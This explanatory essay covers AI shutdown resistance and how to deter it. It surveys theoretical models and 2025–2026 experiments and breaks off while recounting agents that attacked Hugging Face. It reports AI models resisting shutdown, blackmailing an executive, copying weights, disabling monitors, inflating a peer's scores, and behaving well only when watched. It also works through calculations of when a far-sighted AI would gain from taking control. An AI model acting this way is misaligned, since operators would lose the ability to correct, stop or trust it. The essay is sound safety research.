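An AI that wants its goal achieved, no matter who achieves it, resembles the pilot who is willing to die to sink a carrier. Retraining may be worse for it than deletion, because the retrained model could work against the old goal. An AI that values only its present score has no reason to care what happens to it afterwards, so threats of later punishment do not affect it and it has little reason to plan an escape. A real model may not fit any row neatly, since it may have several aims or pursue none consistently.

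Copying makes some of these threats much weaker. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI is as easy to copy as any other file, and that copies with identical goals may act as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. Such a group loses almost nothing if it makes an attempt and operators stop one instance in response.

Suppose each attempt has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, and operators respond to a failed attempt only by stopping the instance that made it. A thousand attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If operators instead notice half of the failures and withdraw every copy the first time they notice one, the chance of a success before the withdrawal is about 0.2 per cent. Withdrawing every copy works whatever the AI values, but only if operators control all the copies and the attempts come one after another.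 A thousand simultaneous attempts would still have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

### Why most goals give a reason to stay running

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation is useful for achieving almost any goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a line from its co-author, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," and explains that self-preservation is useful even to a robot that is otherwise indifferent to its own survival, because it cannot achieve its goal once it is off.

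A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee may respond to a threat of shutdown, or try to prevent shutdown, even if it places no value on its own existence. This is because it can't fetch the coffee once it is shut down. It is a survival-indifferent attacker only if shutdown would make no difference to its goal, perhaps because another robot will fetch the coffee.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Omohundro's argument gives grounds to fear a catastrophe only with further assumptions. An AI may have several goals, and some of them, such as respecting what people want, may count against staying on. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so an AI about to cause one might serve its goals better by stopping. These objections show that the argument does not prove that AIs will resist shutdown when it matters most. But the coffee robot still has a reason to stay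 on, and an AI that cared little about people would have the same reason.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that resistance to shutdown could be typical in unfamiliar situations. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any goal that leads to the right behaviour during training. If a goal favours shutdown in some new situation, we can create another goal by swapping the values it gives to being off and to a state the AI could keep revisiting. A sufficiently patient AI with this second goal would avoid shutdown. If there are many such states, goals that favour shutdown are rare.

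Thorstad rejects the assumption that these goals are equally likely, because models learn general lessons from their training. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never encountered one. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour them in new situations, though the theorem cannot show how reliably.

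### Far-sighted AIs

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that gains r units of value at every step it runs and faces a probability p of shutdown at each step. A discount factor, γ, measures how much the AI cares about the future. At 0.99, a unit gained one step later is worth 0.99 now, and at 0.5 it is worth only half. If the AI never resists, its expected value is

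r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The table shows the effect of removing a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, when each step is worth one unit.

| Discount factor | Expected value with the risk | Expected value without it | Gain from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 100 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 90.99 | 1,000 | 909.01 |

An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 can nearly double its expected value by removing the risk of shutdown, while one with a factor of 0.5 gains almost nothing. The far-sighted AI has more to lose, so a threat of shutdown influences it more but also gives it more reason to disable the threat.

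In Saklakov's model, the AI can end the risk for good by taking control from its operators, but it gives up one step's gains and whatever it loses in the conflict. If it loses nothing in the conflict, taking control is worth 99 at a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 50.25 for complying. At a discount factor of 0.5, taking control is worth 1 and complying is worth 1.98, so the AI complies.

The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the AI with a factor of 0.99 would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were at least about 51 per cent, so a defence that stopped half of its attempts would deter it.

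This changes if the AI expects to lose everything anyway. If the operators will shut it down after this step however it behaves, complying is worth only 1, and a takeover is worth trying even if its chance of success is just over 1 per cent. If they would never shut down an AI that behaved well, complying is worth the full 100, and even a takeover that is certain to succeed is not worth the lost step. A threat of shutdown therefore works best when good behaviour removes it, just as taking due care removes liability under a negligence rule. Operators can rarely promise this, because they also replace models that have behaved well.

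### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a robot would choose to leave its off switch working. In their game, a robot with a plan can carry it out without asking, switch itself off, or tell a human the plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. The robot's objective is to do what is best for her, but it is uncertain what that is.

Suppose a person can switch a robot off, and the robot believes its plan is equally likely to benefit her by 10 or harm her by 6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, she will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, which is worth 5 on average. The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch working and letting her decide, because she knows whether the plan is good.

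This depends on her making good decisions. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 5 − 8e, which is less than 2 when e is above 3/8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

The robot also has no reason to wait if it is certain of its plan's value. If it is sure the plan is worth 10, it gains nothing by asking, and asking is worse than acting if the human might make a mistake. This is true even if the robot's confidence is misplaced.

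A robot that wants what is best for the human loses nothing it values when she correctly stops a bad plan. The off switch can therefore protect her without deterrence, even if the robot is indifferent to its own survival. This depends on the robot caring about her interests, because a robot that was only uncertain about them would have no reason to wait for her decision.

Thorstad thinks that even an imperfect AI might care enough about what people want. He compares it to his dog, which does not always do what he wants but will not eat him. The dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that would otherwise keep running may stop when asked, because the request suggests that continuing is dangerous or because the AI has some regard for people's wishes.

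People must also be willing to use the switch. Conitzer warns in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that they may misjudge an AI, or keep a dangerous one running because it is useful to them.

### An AI that is neutral about shutdown

Thornley proposes to make AIs neutral about how long they run. To be useful, an AI that makes money for its owner has to prefer a long run in which it makes $2 to an equally long run in which it makes $1. The difficulty arises when these are compared with a short run that ends when someone switches the AI off early.

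An AI's preferences are complete if, whenever it has no preference between two outcomes, any small improvement to one would make it prefer that one. If such an AI is indifferent between the short run and the long run that makes $1, it prefers the long run that makes $2 to the short run and has a reason to prevent shutdown. If it is instead indifferent between the short run and the $2 run, it prefers the short run to the $1 run and may have a reason to cause shutdown. Thornley proves that an AI with complete preferences must have at least one of these two preferences.

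Thornley's solution is to give the AI incomplete preferences. Someone who cannot choose between careers as an accountant and a clown would probably still be undecided if one of them paid an extra dollar. An AI could be similarly undecided between runs of different lengths, but still prefer to make more money in a run of any given length. It would not pay to change how long it ran, so operators would only have to make interfering with the shutdown switch cost it a little money. To train it, Thornley would give it less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, which encourages it to choose between lengths at random.

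This design deliberately creates an AI that threats of shutdown cannot influence. Operators could still influence it by changing what it can achieve in a run of a given length, for example by offering it better tools or making an attack likely to fail.

In 2026, Cullen and colleagues tested a version of the training in simple games where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. Thorstad reports that the agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game, without favouring longer games.

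Thorstad objects that this neutrality reduces performance. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers a hundred. A neutral agent plays each half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent always plays the long game and collects a hundred. Yet the neutral agent gets the highest possible score on the measure of usefulness that Cullen and colleagues used, because that measure compares agents only with the best possible play in a game of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely ordinary AIs are to resist shutdown in dangerous situations, and Thorstad thinks no one has shown that they are likely to.

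### An AI that wants to be shut down

Conitzer explores giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, an idea other researchers had also discussed. Its second goal would be a useful task, which it would pursue if it could not shut itself down. Alternatively, the operators could promise to shut it down once it had done the task reasonably well. The design would act as a safeguard, because an AI of ordinary ability would do the task, but an unexpectedly powerful one would find a way to shut itself down.

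To make this more likely, Conitzer would place the off switch between two barriers. The inner barrier would be weak enough that any AI with worrying abilities could get through it and reach the switch. The outer one would be as strong as possible.

Threatening to shut down an AI that wants to be shut down would encourage it to misbehave, just as threatening to kill an attacker who seeks death would encourage the attack. Thornley points out that an AI can get itself switched off by behaving in ways people dislike. If finishing its work would bring shutdown in a day but a serious misdeed would bring it in a minute, the AI might choose the misdeed, and its operators could hardly leave it running just to avoid rewarding it.

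Conitzer also warns that the AI might cause great destruction to shut itself down, or first create other AIs to make sure it stayed off. It might also delay while it arranged the world to suit its plan. If it did switch itself off, its operators might strengthen the inner barrier and restart it, which would defeat the purpose of the safety valve. He presents the safety valve as an addition to other safety measures.

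Training might also fail to produce the intended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an AI that learns to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake. It might then avoid shutting down so that it can keep taking those steps.

### Harm that a switch cannot undo

An AI that does not resist shutdown could still do harm, but *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) argues that the damage would probably be limited, because the AI would not try to avoid shutdown by hiding its intentions, and its operators would shut it down as soon as they noticed the harmful behaviour.

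This is reasonable if the harm is slow, visible and repairable. If an AI corrupts ten records a minute and its operators stop it after half an hour, they have 300 records to restore. If it corrupts 10,000 a minute, they have 300,000, even though it did nothing to resist. Harm that spreads by itself can be worse still. If it doubles every five minutes, it will be 64 times as large after half an hour.

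Stopping an AI does not help if the harm is already complete. The AI may have published a secret or deleted the only copy of a file before anyone could stop it. Programs it started on other computers may also keep running. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* partly addresses this by suggesting that an AI could count as safe if it has shut down without creating remote subagents, though it notes that this may be hard to measure.

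An AI that is neutral about shutdown may still have other reasons to hide what it does. For example, it might conceal a mistake to protect its score, and its operators might then notice the damage late or not at all. Its willingness to be switched off therefore limits harm only after someone has noticed the harm and decided to act. To prevent fast or irreversible harm, operators need to stop the action beforehand, for instance by requiring approval or denying the AI the necessary access.

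### Giving AIs something to lose

Legal penalties may not deter an AI that already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein note that AI systems are currently the property of their owners, who have good reason to replace or retrain any whose goals differ from theirs. A further penalty would then add no deterrence, just as executing murderers adds none in Stigler's example of a state that already executes people for minor assault.

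One model of conflict between humans and AIs is a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack means shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the AIs. An AI attack means permanently taking power from humans.

| What happens | Humans get | AIs get |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side attacks | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Only humans attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| Only AIs attack | 0 | 5,000 |
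| Both sides attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and each gets 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. The numbers are illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

A legal right not to be deleted might not solve the problem. Owners could still make AIs work for them, but would have to treat them somewhat better. This would bring peace only if the AIs got more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting and humans kept more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. That is possible with 5,000 to divide, but not if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999. AIs might also doubt that humans would keep the promise, since it would cost them money and the AIs might be growing more powerful.

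Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use for its own goals. A court could enforce that contract, but it might not be able to enforce a promise of peace, because there might be no court left after a successful attack. If each trade is worth 3 to each side and attacking is worth 5,000, each side gains more from 1,667 trades than from attacking.

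This calculation gives distant trades the same value as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But with a discount factor of 0.99 per trade, even an endless series of trades is worth only 300. On their figures, trade can be worth more than attacking only if the discount factor is above 0.9994. Larger gains from each trade would lower this threshold, but the offer still works best on far-sighted AIs, which also have the most reason to remove a risk of shutdown.

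Even when trade is worth more, each side needs some confidence that the other will not attack. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is better only if the other side is more likely than not to trade. If it is worth 10,000, a chance of just over one in six that the other side will trade is enough.

The proposal is meant for moderately powerful AIs. Humans can switch off a weak AI, and an extremely powerful one might defeat humans with few losses and need nothing from them. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side would expect to get 40 per cent of the original resources by fighting, so it would prefer any peaceful division that gave it more. If the AIs had a 90 per cent chance of winning, they would expect 72 per cent, and humans would have to offer them at least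 that much to avoid war.

Trade could also make AIs rich enough to become dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to increase their ability to harm humans. They also argue against giving AIs rights to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private.

They prefer not to base AI rights on whether AIs can suffer, because philosophers and scientists disagree about that. But if some AIs have morally important interests, that would be a reason to protect them even when doing so did not make humans safer.

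Trade would appeal to an AI that needs resources for its goal or wants to keep running, but an AI that values only its present score would gain little from it.

### Deals with AIs that hide their goals

A developer could offer an AI a deal without a change in the law. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that secretly have goals their developers did not intend but are not yet powerful enough to act on them openly. It focuses on those with at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. More capable models would soon replace them, so they have little to gain by waiting.

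Under the proposed deal, such an AI would reveal its goals, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security weaknesses it knew about. In return, the developer would give money to a foundation that represented the AI's interests. The foundation would usually invest most of the money until people could better check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

Suppose the AI values control at 1,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of getting it, so resisting is worth 10. An offer worth 30 is better, even if the AI thinks the developer is only 50 per cent likely to honour it. If the AI's chance of getting control were 20 per cent, the offer would have to be worth more than 400 at the same likelihood of being honoured. Powerful AIs may therefore refuse any deal that humans could accept, unless they are satisfied with a small share of the world's resources.

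An AI's motive also affects whether an offer could influence it. An AI that values its own welfare has more reason to make a deal with humans, because it cannot count on a later model to care about that welfare. If it instead wants a goal achieved, no matter who achieves it, it may prefer to help a successor that shares the goal.

The main difficulty, according to Redwood Research, is getting the AI to believe an offer. The AI may know that developers try to teach models false facts, and suspect that the offer is false too. Negotiating is also risky for the AI, because by default it forgets the conversation while the humans remember what it revealed. A larger payment can make up for some doubt, but an implausibly generous offer may look false. Developers could build trust by paying immediately for improvements they can check, and by giving the foundation's trustees a legal duty to represent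 the AI.

The AI's promises also have to be credible. A promise by one instance is useless unless the other instances know about it and keep it, so Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal.

Offers of payment might also lead harmless models to claim that they have hidden goals. Redwood Research therefore suggests paying only AIs that are actually scheming and able to help. But this would reward AIs that had sabotaged their developers and give nothing to those that had been honest. The proposal leaves open whether developers should, partly for moral reasons, also make deals with other AIs.

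### Threatening deletion as a test

A threat could also help developers find out what an AI values. Guive, writing on the forum LessWrong, develops an earlier suggestion by Matthew Barnett for detecting scheming. Scheming here means manipulating one's own training to gain power later for goals the developers did not intend. It is hard to detect because a schemer has reason to behave well until it is powerful enough to succeed. If developers truthfully tell a scheming model that they are about to delete its weights, it can no longer gain by waiting.

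If a model tried to escape, or offered to confess in return for a later reward, that would be evidence of scheming. Accepting deletion would be evidence against scheming. Suppose 10 models in 100 are schemers, and that 60 per cent of schemers would resist deletion but only 5 per cent of other models would. A model that resists then has a 57 per cent chance of being a schemer, and one that accepts has about a 4.5 per cent chance. If only 10 per cent of schemers would resist, a model that accepts still has a 9.5 per cent chance of being one, so developers learn almost nothing from its acceptance.

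A schemer might accept deletion because it thinks the developers are bluffing. Guive suggests that the developers sign a contract to pay a third party a ruinous sum, such as $10 billion, if they fail to delete a model that accepts deletion. They could then show the model the contract and press reports about it.

A schemer that values its goal more than the survival of its weights might also accept, and so pass the test. Accepting could make similar models look safe, which would help a future model with the same goal. Guive thinks this is less likely if the AI's goals concern itself, such as increasing its own reward.

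Resisting makes no sense for a schemer with almost no chance of escaping. One commenter on the proposal argued that a credible reward for confessing would account for most of the proposal's effect. Another supported such offers even without the threat of deletion, but thought the threat made the result more informative, since a schemer not facing deletion might refuse the reward and wait for a chance to rebel.

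The test also raises a moral problem, because the developers would have to delete the models that passed it by cooperating, and those models might have morally important interests. Guive recognises the risk of treating AIs unfairly. Some replies suggested making the threat more convincing by deleting a model's neurons one at a time until it cooperated, or by damaging it temporarily and then restoring it, which one comment likened to "pharmacological torture".

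## Experiments on whether AI models act to avoid shutdown

Several research groups have tested how often AI models hinder a shutdown, either their own or another system's, when they have the chance. The rates range from zero to almost 100 per cent. Much of the variation comes from what the researchers told the model, including whether it had a task to finish and whether it should allow the shutdown.

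### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave models a series of maths problems, which they requested one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would start a script that shut the model down. Palisade recorded resistance if the model still answered later problems.

In the first trials in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to comply. The number fell to 7 in 100 when the instructions included the words "allow yourself to be shut down". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026), a review of these experiments, reports that Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time.

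Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues then tested thirteen models. Thorstad reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. A line in the user's prompt telling them to comply reduced this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Explaining that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task left Grok 4 at 67 per cent. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". (Chin puts Grok 4 at about 90 per cent even under the strictest wording. Thorstad gives a figure for each wording, so his account is probably more reliable.)

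Thorstad doesn't find the high initial rates surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Once the prompt told models to comply, one of the thirteen accounted for most of the resistance. He also points out that Palisade used a single kind of task, in which carrying on did no significant harm. In December 2025 Palisade tried a similar test on a robot, which also showed some resistance. As before, an instruction to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it.

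### Models facing replacement

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Anthropic told each model that a company had bought it to work as an email agent, and gave it access to the company's emails and a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing.

In one test, the model learned from emails that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Chin reports that most of the models tried blackmail, corporate spying or something similar when Anthropic had deliberately removed the less harmful options. Instructing the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information made this less common but did not end it. Anthropic said that it had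 not seen such behaviour in real use.

LawAI describes the models as acting "to avoid being replaced or shut down", but this test cannot isolate that motive, because replacement would also have kept the model from pursuing its assigned goal.

An earlier study suggests that the wording of the goal matters. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported giving OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and letting it discover that it would soon be replaced. The model tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of tests and to disable the system monitoring it in about 5 per cent. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable the monitoring system in less than 1 per cent.

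In May 2026 Anthropic reported that training Claude on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs had cut the rate of blackmail in its test from 65 to 19 per cent. The rate for its more recent models is at or near zero. Chin doubts that fixing one bad behaviour removes its cause. In other high-stakes tests, Anthropic has found models secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud.

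### Protecting another model

A model may also hinder the shutdown of another system. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, Potter and colleagues had one model assess another model's work or manage the server that held the other model's weights. If the first model did its job honestly, the second would be shut down or lost. The instructions did not ask the first model to protect the second. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the first model learned about its relationship with the second from documents it came across while working (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

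All eight models in the study protected the other model in some way. They inflated its scores, tampered with the shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, or behaved honestly only when they expected to be monitored. The rates of these behaviours reached 99 per cent in some conditions and were higher if the two models had worked well together.

Models also protected themselves more when another model was present. The Jerusalem Post reported that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1 per cent of runs when alone and 31 per cent with a peer present.

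The direction of these results has held up better than their size. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the eight models, ran each combination of model, scenario and relationship 50 times and confirmed that models generally did more for a cooperative peer. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some of those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up. The Jerusalem Post's figure of 99.7 per cent for that model's interference on behalf of a peer may therefore not apply to the version now in use.

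The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Models protected the human about as often, so they do not seem to have been favouring other AI models. Some Claude models openly refused to take part on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical. An open refusal also hinders a shutdown, but the operator knows about it and can carry out the shutdown by other means.

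Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford gave AI agents no task to finish and told them only to examine their environment, which contained a mechanism for shutting down another agent. Across 17 models, the agents sabotaged this mechanism in 38.3 per cent of runs, compared with 8.4 per cent in control runs, according to *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), an account of the study by the German trade site etailment.

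Sabotage was more common when there were more agents and when the shutdown appeared more final. It was less common when the agent due for shutdown was a stranger to the others, and much less common when the environment presented shutdown as routine. An explicit ban only partly reduced it. Giving the agents an unrelated task stopped nearly all interference, but interference rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown. These results matter most to operators who use AI agents to monitor and switch off other agents.

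### Current models asked to stop

The newest results address the simpler question of whether a model stops work when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a shutdown request into records of agents at work and asked seven current models to continue from there. It used six differently worded requests at ten points in each of 150 records, for a total of 63,000 tests across all seven models.

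A request to stop might come from an impostor, so researchers gave the models a way to check whether the request carried the operator's signature. With this check available, models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and 3.6 per cent of those based on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. In recorded sessions with real developers, the rate was 1.4 per cent.

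The next table compares these results with a smaller set of 300 tests per model and benchmark, in which the model had no way to check the request. The last column shows how often the model stopped because of a fake request hidden in a file or other data it was reading. Stopping was the wrong response in those cases, since anyone able to plant such text could halt the agent.

| Model | Software repairs, with check | Software repairs, no check | Command line, with check | Command line, no check | Obeyed a fake request |
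|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

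Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unverifiable requests at the command line but none of those it could verify, and it obeyed only one fake request. Much of its apparent resistance may therefore be caution about who is giving the order. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, seldom ignored a genuine request but was easily fooled by fake ones.

Some models checked a request, learned that it was genuine and still did not stop, but this happened in fewer than 1% of all responses in each setting. Not stopping is also a much milder failure than those in the other experiments, because it includes postponing, refusing or carrying on with the work. Biyani and colleagues did not give the models a shutdown mechanism to sabotage.

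### Why a model might carry on

In most tests that interrupt a model's work, the simplest explanation for resistance to shutdown is that the model is trying to finish its assigned task. Palisade's researchers suggested that training on maths and coding could encourage this, since it rewards correct answers and may teach models to get round obstacles. According to Fortune, Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not emphasise a goal.

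ShutdownMod provides some further support. Among the responses that failed to stop, between 12 and 26 per cent, depending on the setting, put the task ahead of the request. When told that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop at once, Kimi K3 took this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." In the software repairs, models were also more likely to carry on late in the work, with the rate rising from 0.3 to 1.2 per cent. But Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason may not be the real one, and models gave no reason for about half of the failures in the software repairs.

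The model stopped more often when told that its task had been cancelled than for any other request, as one would expect if it wanted to finish the work. However, unlike some of the other messages, the cancellation message did not threaten to end the running instance, so a model that wanted to keep running would also have had less reason to resist.

The agents in the Stuttgart and Oxford experiments had no unfinished work, so unfinished work cannot explain those results. Giving the agents an unrelated task almost eliminated interference. A task may therefore lead a model to resist a shutdown that would interrupt the task, but distract the model from a shutdown that would not.

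Unclear instructions explain some of the rest. Thorstad describes a follow-up to Palisade's experiment by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind. They told three leading models exactly how to comply, by requesting problems until the script shut them down, and all resistance disappeared. Some of the failures in ShutdownMod also look like confusion. In 18.5 per cent of failures in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. In 39 per cent of failures at the command line, the model called the request suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, which seldom used the check that would have shown whether the request was genuine.

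The evidence for a drive to keep running is mixed. Palisade found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. This fits such a drive, but it also fits a drive to finish the task, which a model that never runs again cannot do. Rajamanoharan and Nanda told their three models that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A model that valued its weights should have resisted more, yet resistance disappeared in this version too. Perhaps the explanation made the request seem more legitimate, and this affected the models' behaviour more than the prospect of being wiped.

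A model may also be imitating stories in which machines fight for their lives. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), an interview with Thilo Hagendorff, whose team ran the Stuttgart study, fits this explanation. It describes the agents' language as emotional and mentions talk of murder. An agent that is told only to look around, and finds that another agent is due to be shut down, may respond as if it were in such a story. Anthropic's success in training Claude on stories about well-behaved AIs also suggests that fiction can influence behaviour, but the company trained Claude on safety principles at the same time, so the result does not show how much the stories contributed. Even if sabotage is imitation, it can still do real damage, such as deleting files.

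Finally, a model may suspect that it is being tested. In Anthropic's study, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning, so tests that look artificial may underestimate resistance. They could also overestimate it if a model takes an obviously staged dilemma as an invitation to play along. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognise tests as tests when they were built from real developer sessions. The failure rate in these tests was higher than in the software repair tests but lower than in the command-line tests. This is no clear evidence that realism raises or lowers resistance, although the three settings also involve different kinds of work.

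### Whether a stated penalty changes behaviour

Deterrence depends on whether a model behaves differently because it expects a penalty for being caught. Palisade's and Anthropic's main tests cannot measure this, because the model faced shutdown or replacement from the start and the researchers attached no further penalty to interfering.

In one of Potter and colleagues' scenarios, a model had to evaluate another model and shut it down if it failed the evaluation. In one version, the researchers told the first model that they were monitoring it and would retrain or replace it if it did not comply. In the other, they told it that nobody was monitoring it. Some models followed the instructions when monitored but protected the other model when they thought they were unobserved.

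This result is consistent with deterrence by punishment, but also with several other explanations. The two versions differ in both the chance of detection and the stated penalty, so either might be responsible. The warning also indicates that the operators care about compliance. That alone could be enough, since o3's interference in the first Palisade trials fell from 79 to 7 runs in 100 after an instruction that mentioned no penalty. A model that has learned to behave well under observation might also respond to the word "monitored", even if the threat of retraining had no effect on it.

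None of the experiments described here varies the penalty while keeping everything else the same. An experiment that did could give a model a points-based task in which it earns 10 points for avoiding a shutdown unnoticed. Researchers would then vary the chance of being caught and the number of points the model loses if caught.

| Chance of being caught | Points lost if caught | Expected gain from interfering |
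|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 4 |
| 60% | 10 | −2 |
| 30% | 30 | −2 |
| 60% | 30 | −14 |

A model that weighs the penalty against the gain would interfere only in the first case. A model that just becomes more obedient when threatened would interfere less in all four cases than it would with no penalty.

Every version would need the same instruction about shutdown, so that adding the threat did not also make the instruction clearer. In another version, the model would lose the points whether or not it interfered. This should not deter a model that weighs consequences, because complying would not prevent the loss. If the model still interfered less often, it would be responding to the tone of the message.

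The researchers could then replace the loss of points with other threats, such as ending the running instance, retraining the model, or deleting its weights. A model that does not value its own survival might respond to a loss of points but ignore a threat to delete it. The researchers would also have to check whether the model believed the threat, and whether it had stopped interfering or was only hiding its interference better.

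Such an experiment needs about 200 runs of each version to reliably detect a fall in interference from 20 to 10 per cent. With only 50 runs of each, the researchers would miss it more often than not. The experiment also needs a situation in which models already interfere fairly often. Most current models stop nearly every time they receive a clear and verifiable request, which leaves little interference for a penalty to reduce.

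### Inferring motives from resistance and compliance

Threatening shutdown may fail to deter even a model that resists being shut down. In Palisade's test, a model that complied would be shut down anyway, so only a worse penalty for resisting, such as deletion, would give it more to lose.

Threatening a harsher penalty could also backfire. Sabotage in the Stuttgart and Oxford study rose when shutdown seemed more final. If the same applies to a model's own shutdown, a threat of deletion would give it more reason to disable whatever could delete it. A model might accept its own deletion to save another model, much as a pilot may accept death to sink a ship. If a model resisted only because it misunderstood the instruction, a clearer instruction would solve the problem without any threat.

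Compliance is equally hard to interpret. When the prompt told GPT-5 to allow shutdown, it never resisted. It might have been indifferent to shutdown, preferred to keep running but given more weight to the instruction, expected interference to fail, or suspected a test. Unless it was indifferent, the prospect of shutdown might still influence it in other situations, such as when it has no instruction to follow.

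Obedience can also hide any preferences a model has. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests, which suggests that it readily follows text that looks like an order. That does not show whether it would take a risk to keep running if no such text appeared. To find out, researchers would have to keep the instruction the same and vary only the consequences for the model, in a situation where it complies some of the time. If it always complies, giving it more to lose may not change anything they can observe.

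## AI agent incidents of 2026 and who answered for them

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike shutdown experiments, the incident was not staged to study the agents' motives, but OpenAI kept most of what the agents wrote while reasoning, which gives some evidence of what they took into account.

### A test that many agents could not pass

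The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through one specified flaw. Some of its 898 tasks appear to be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised without permission.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with help from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Less than a tenth of all the agents joined, compared with more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. The board may not explain all of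 this difference, because the agents that found it usually had impossible tasks and a lot of time to work on them.

About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. Both models ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

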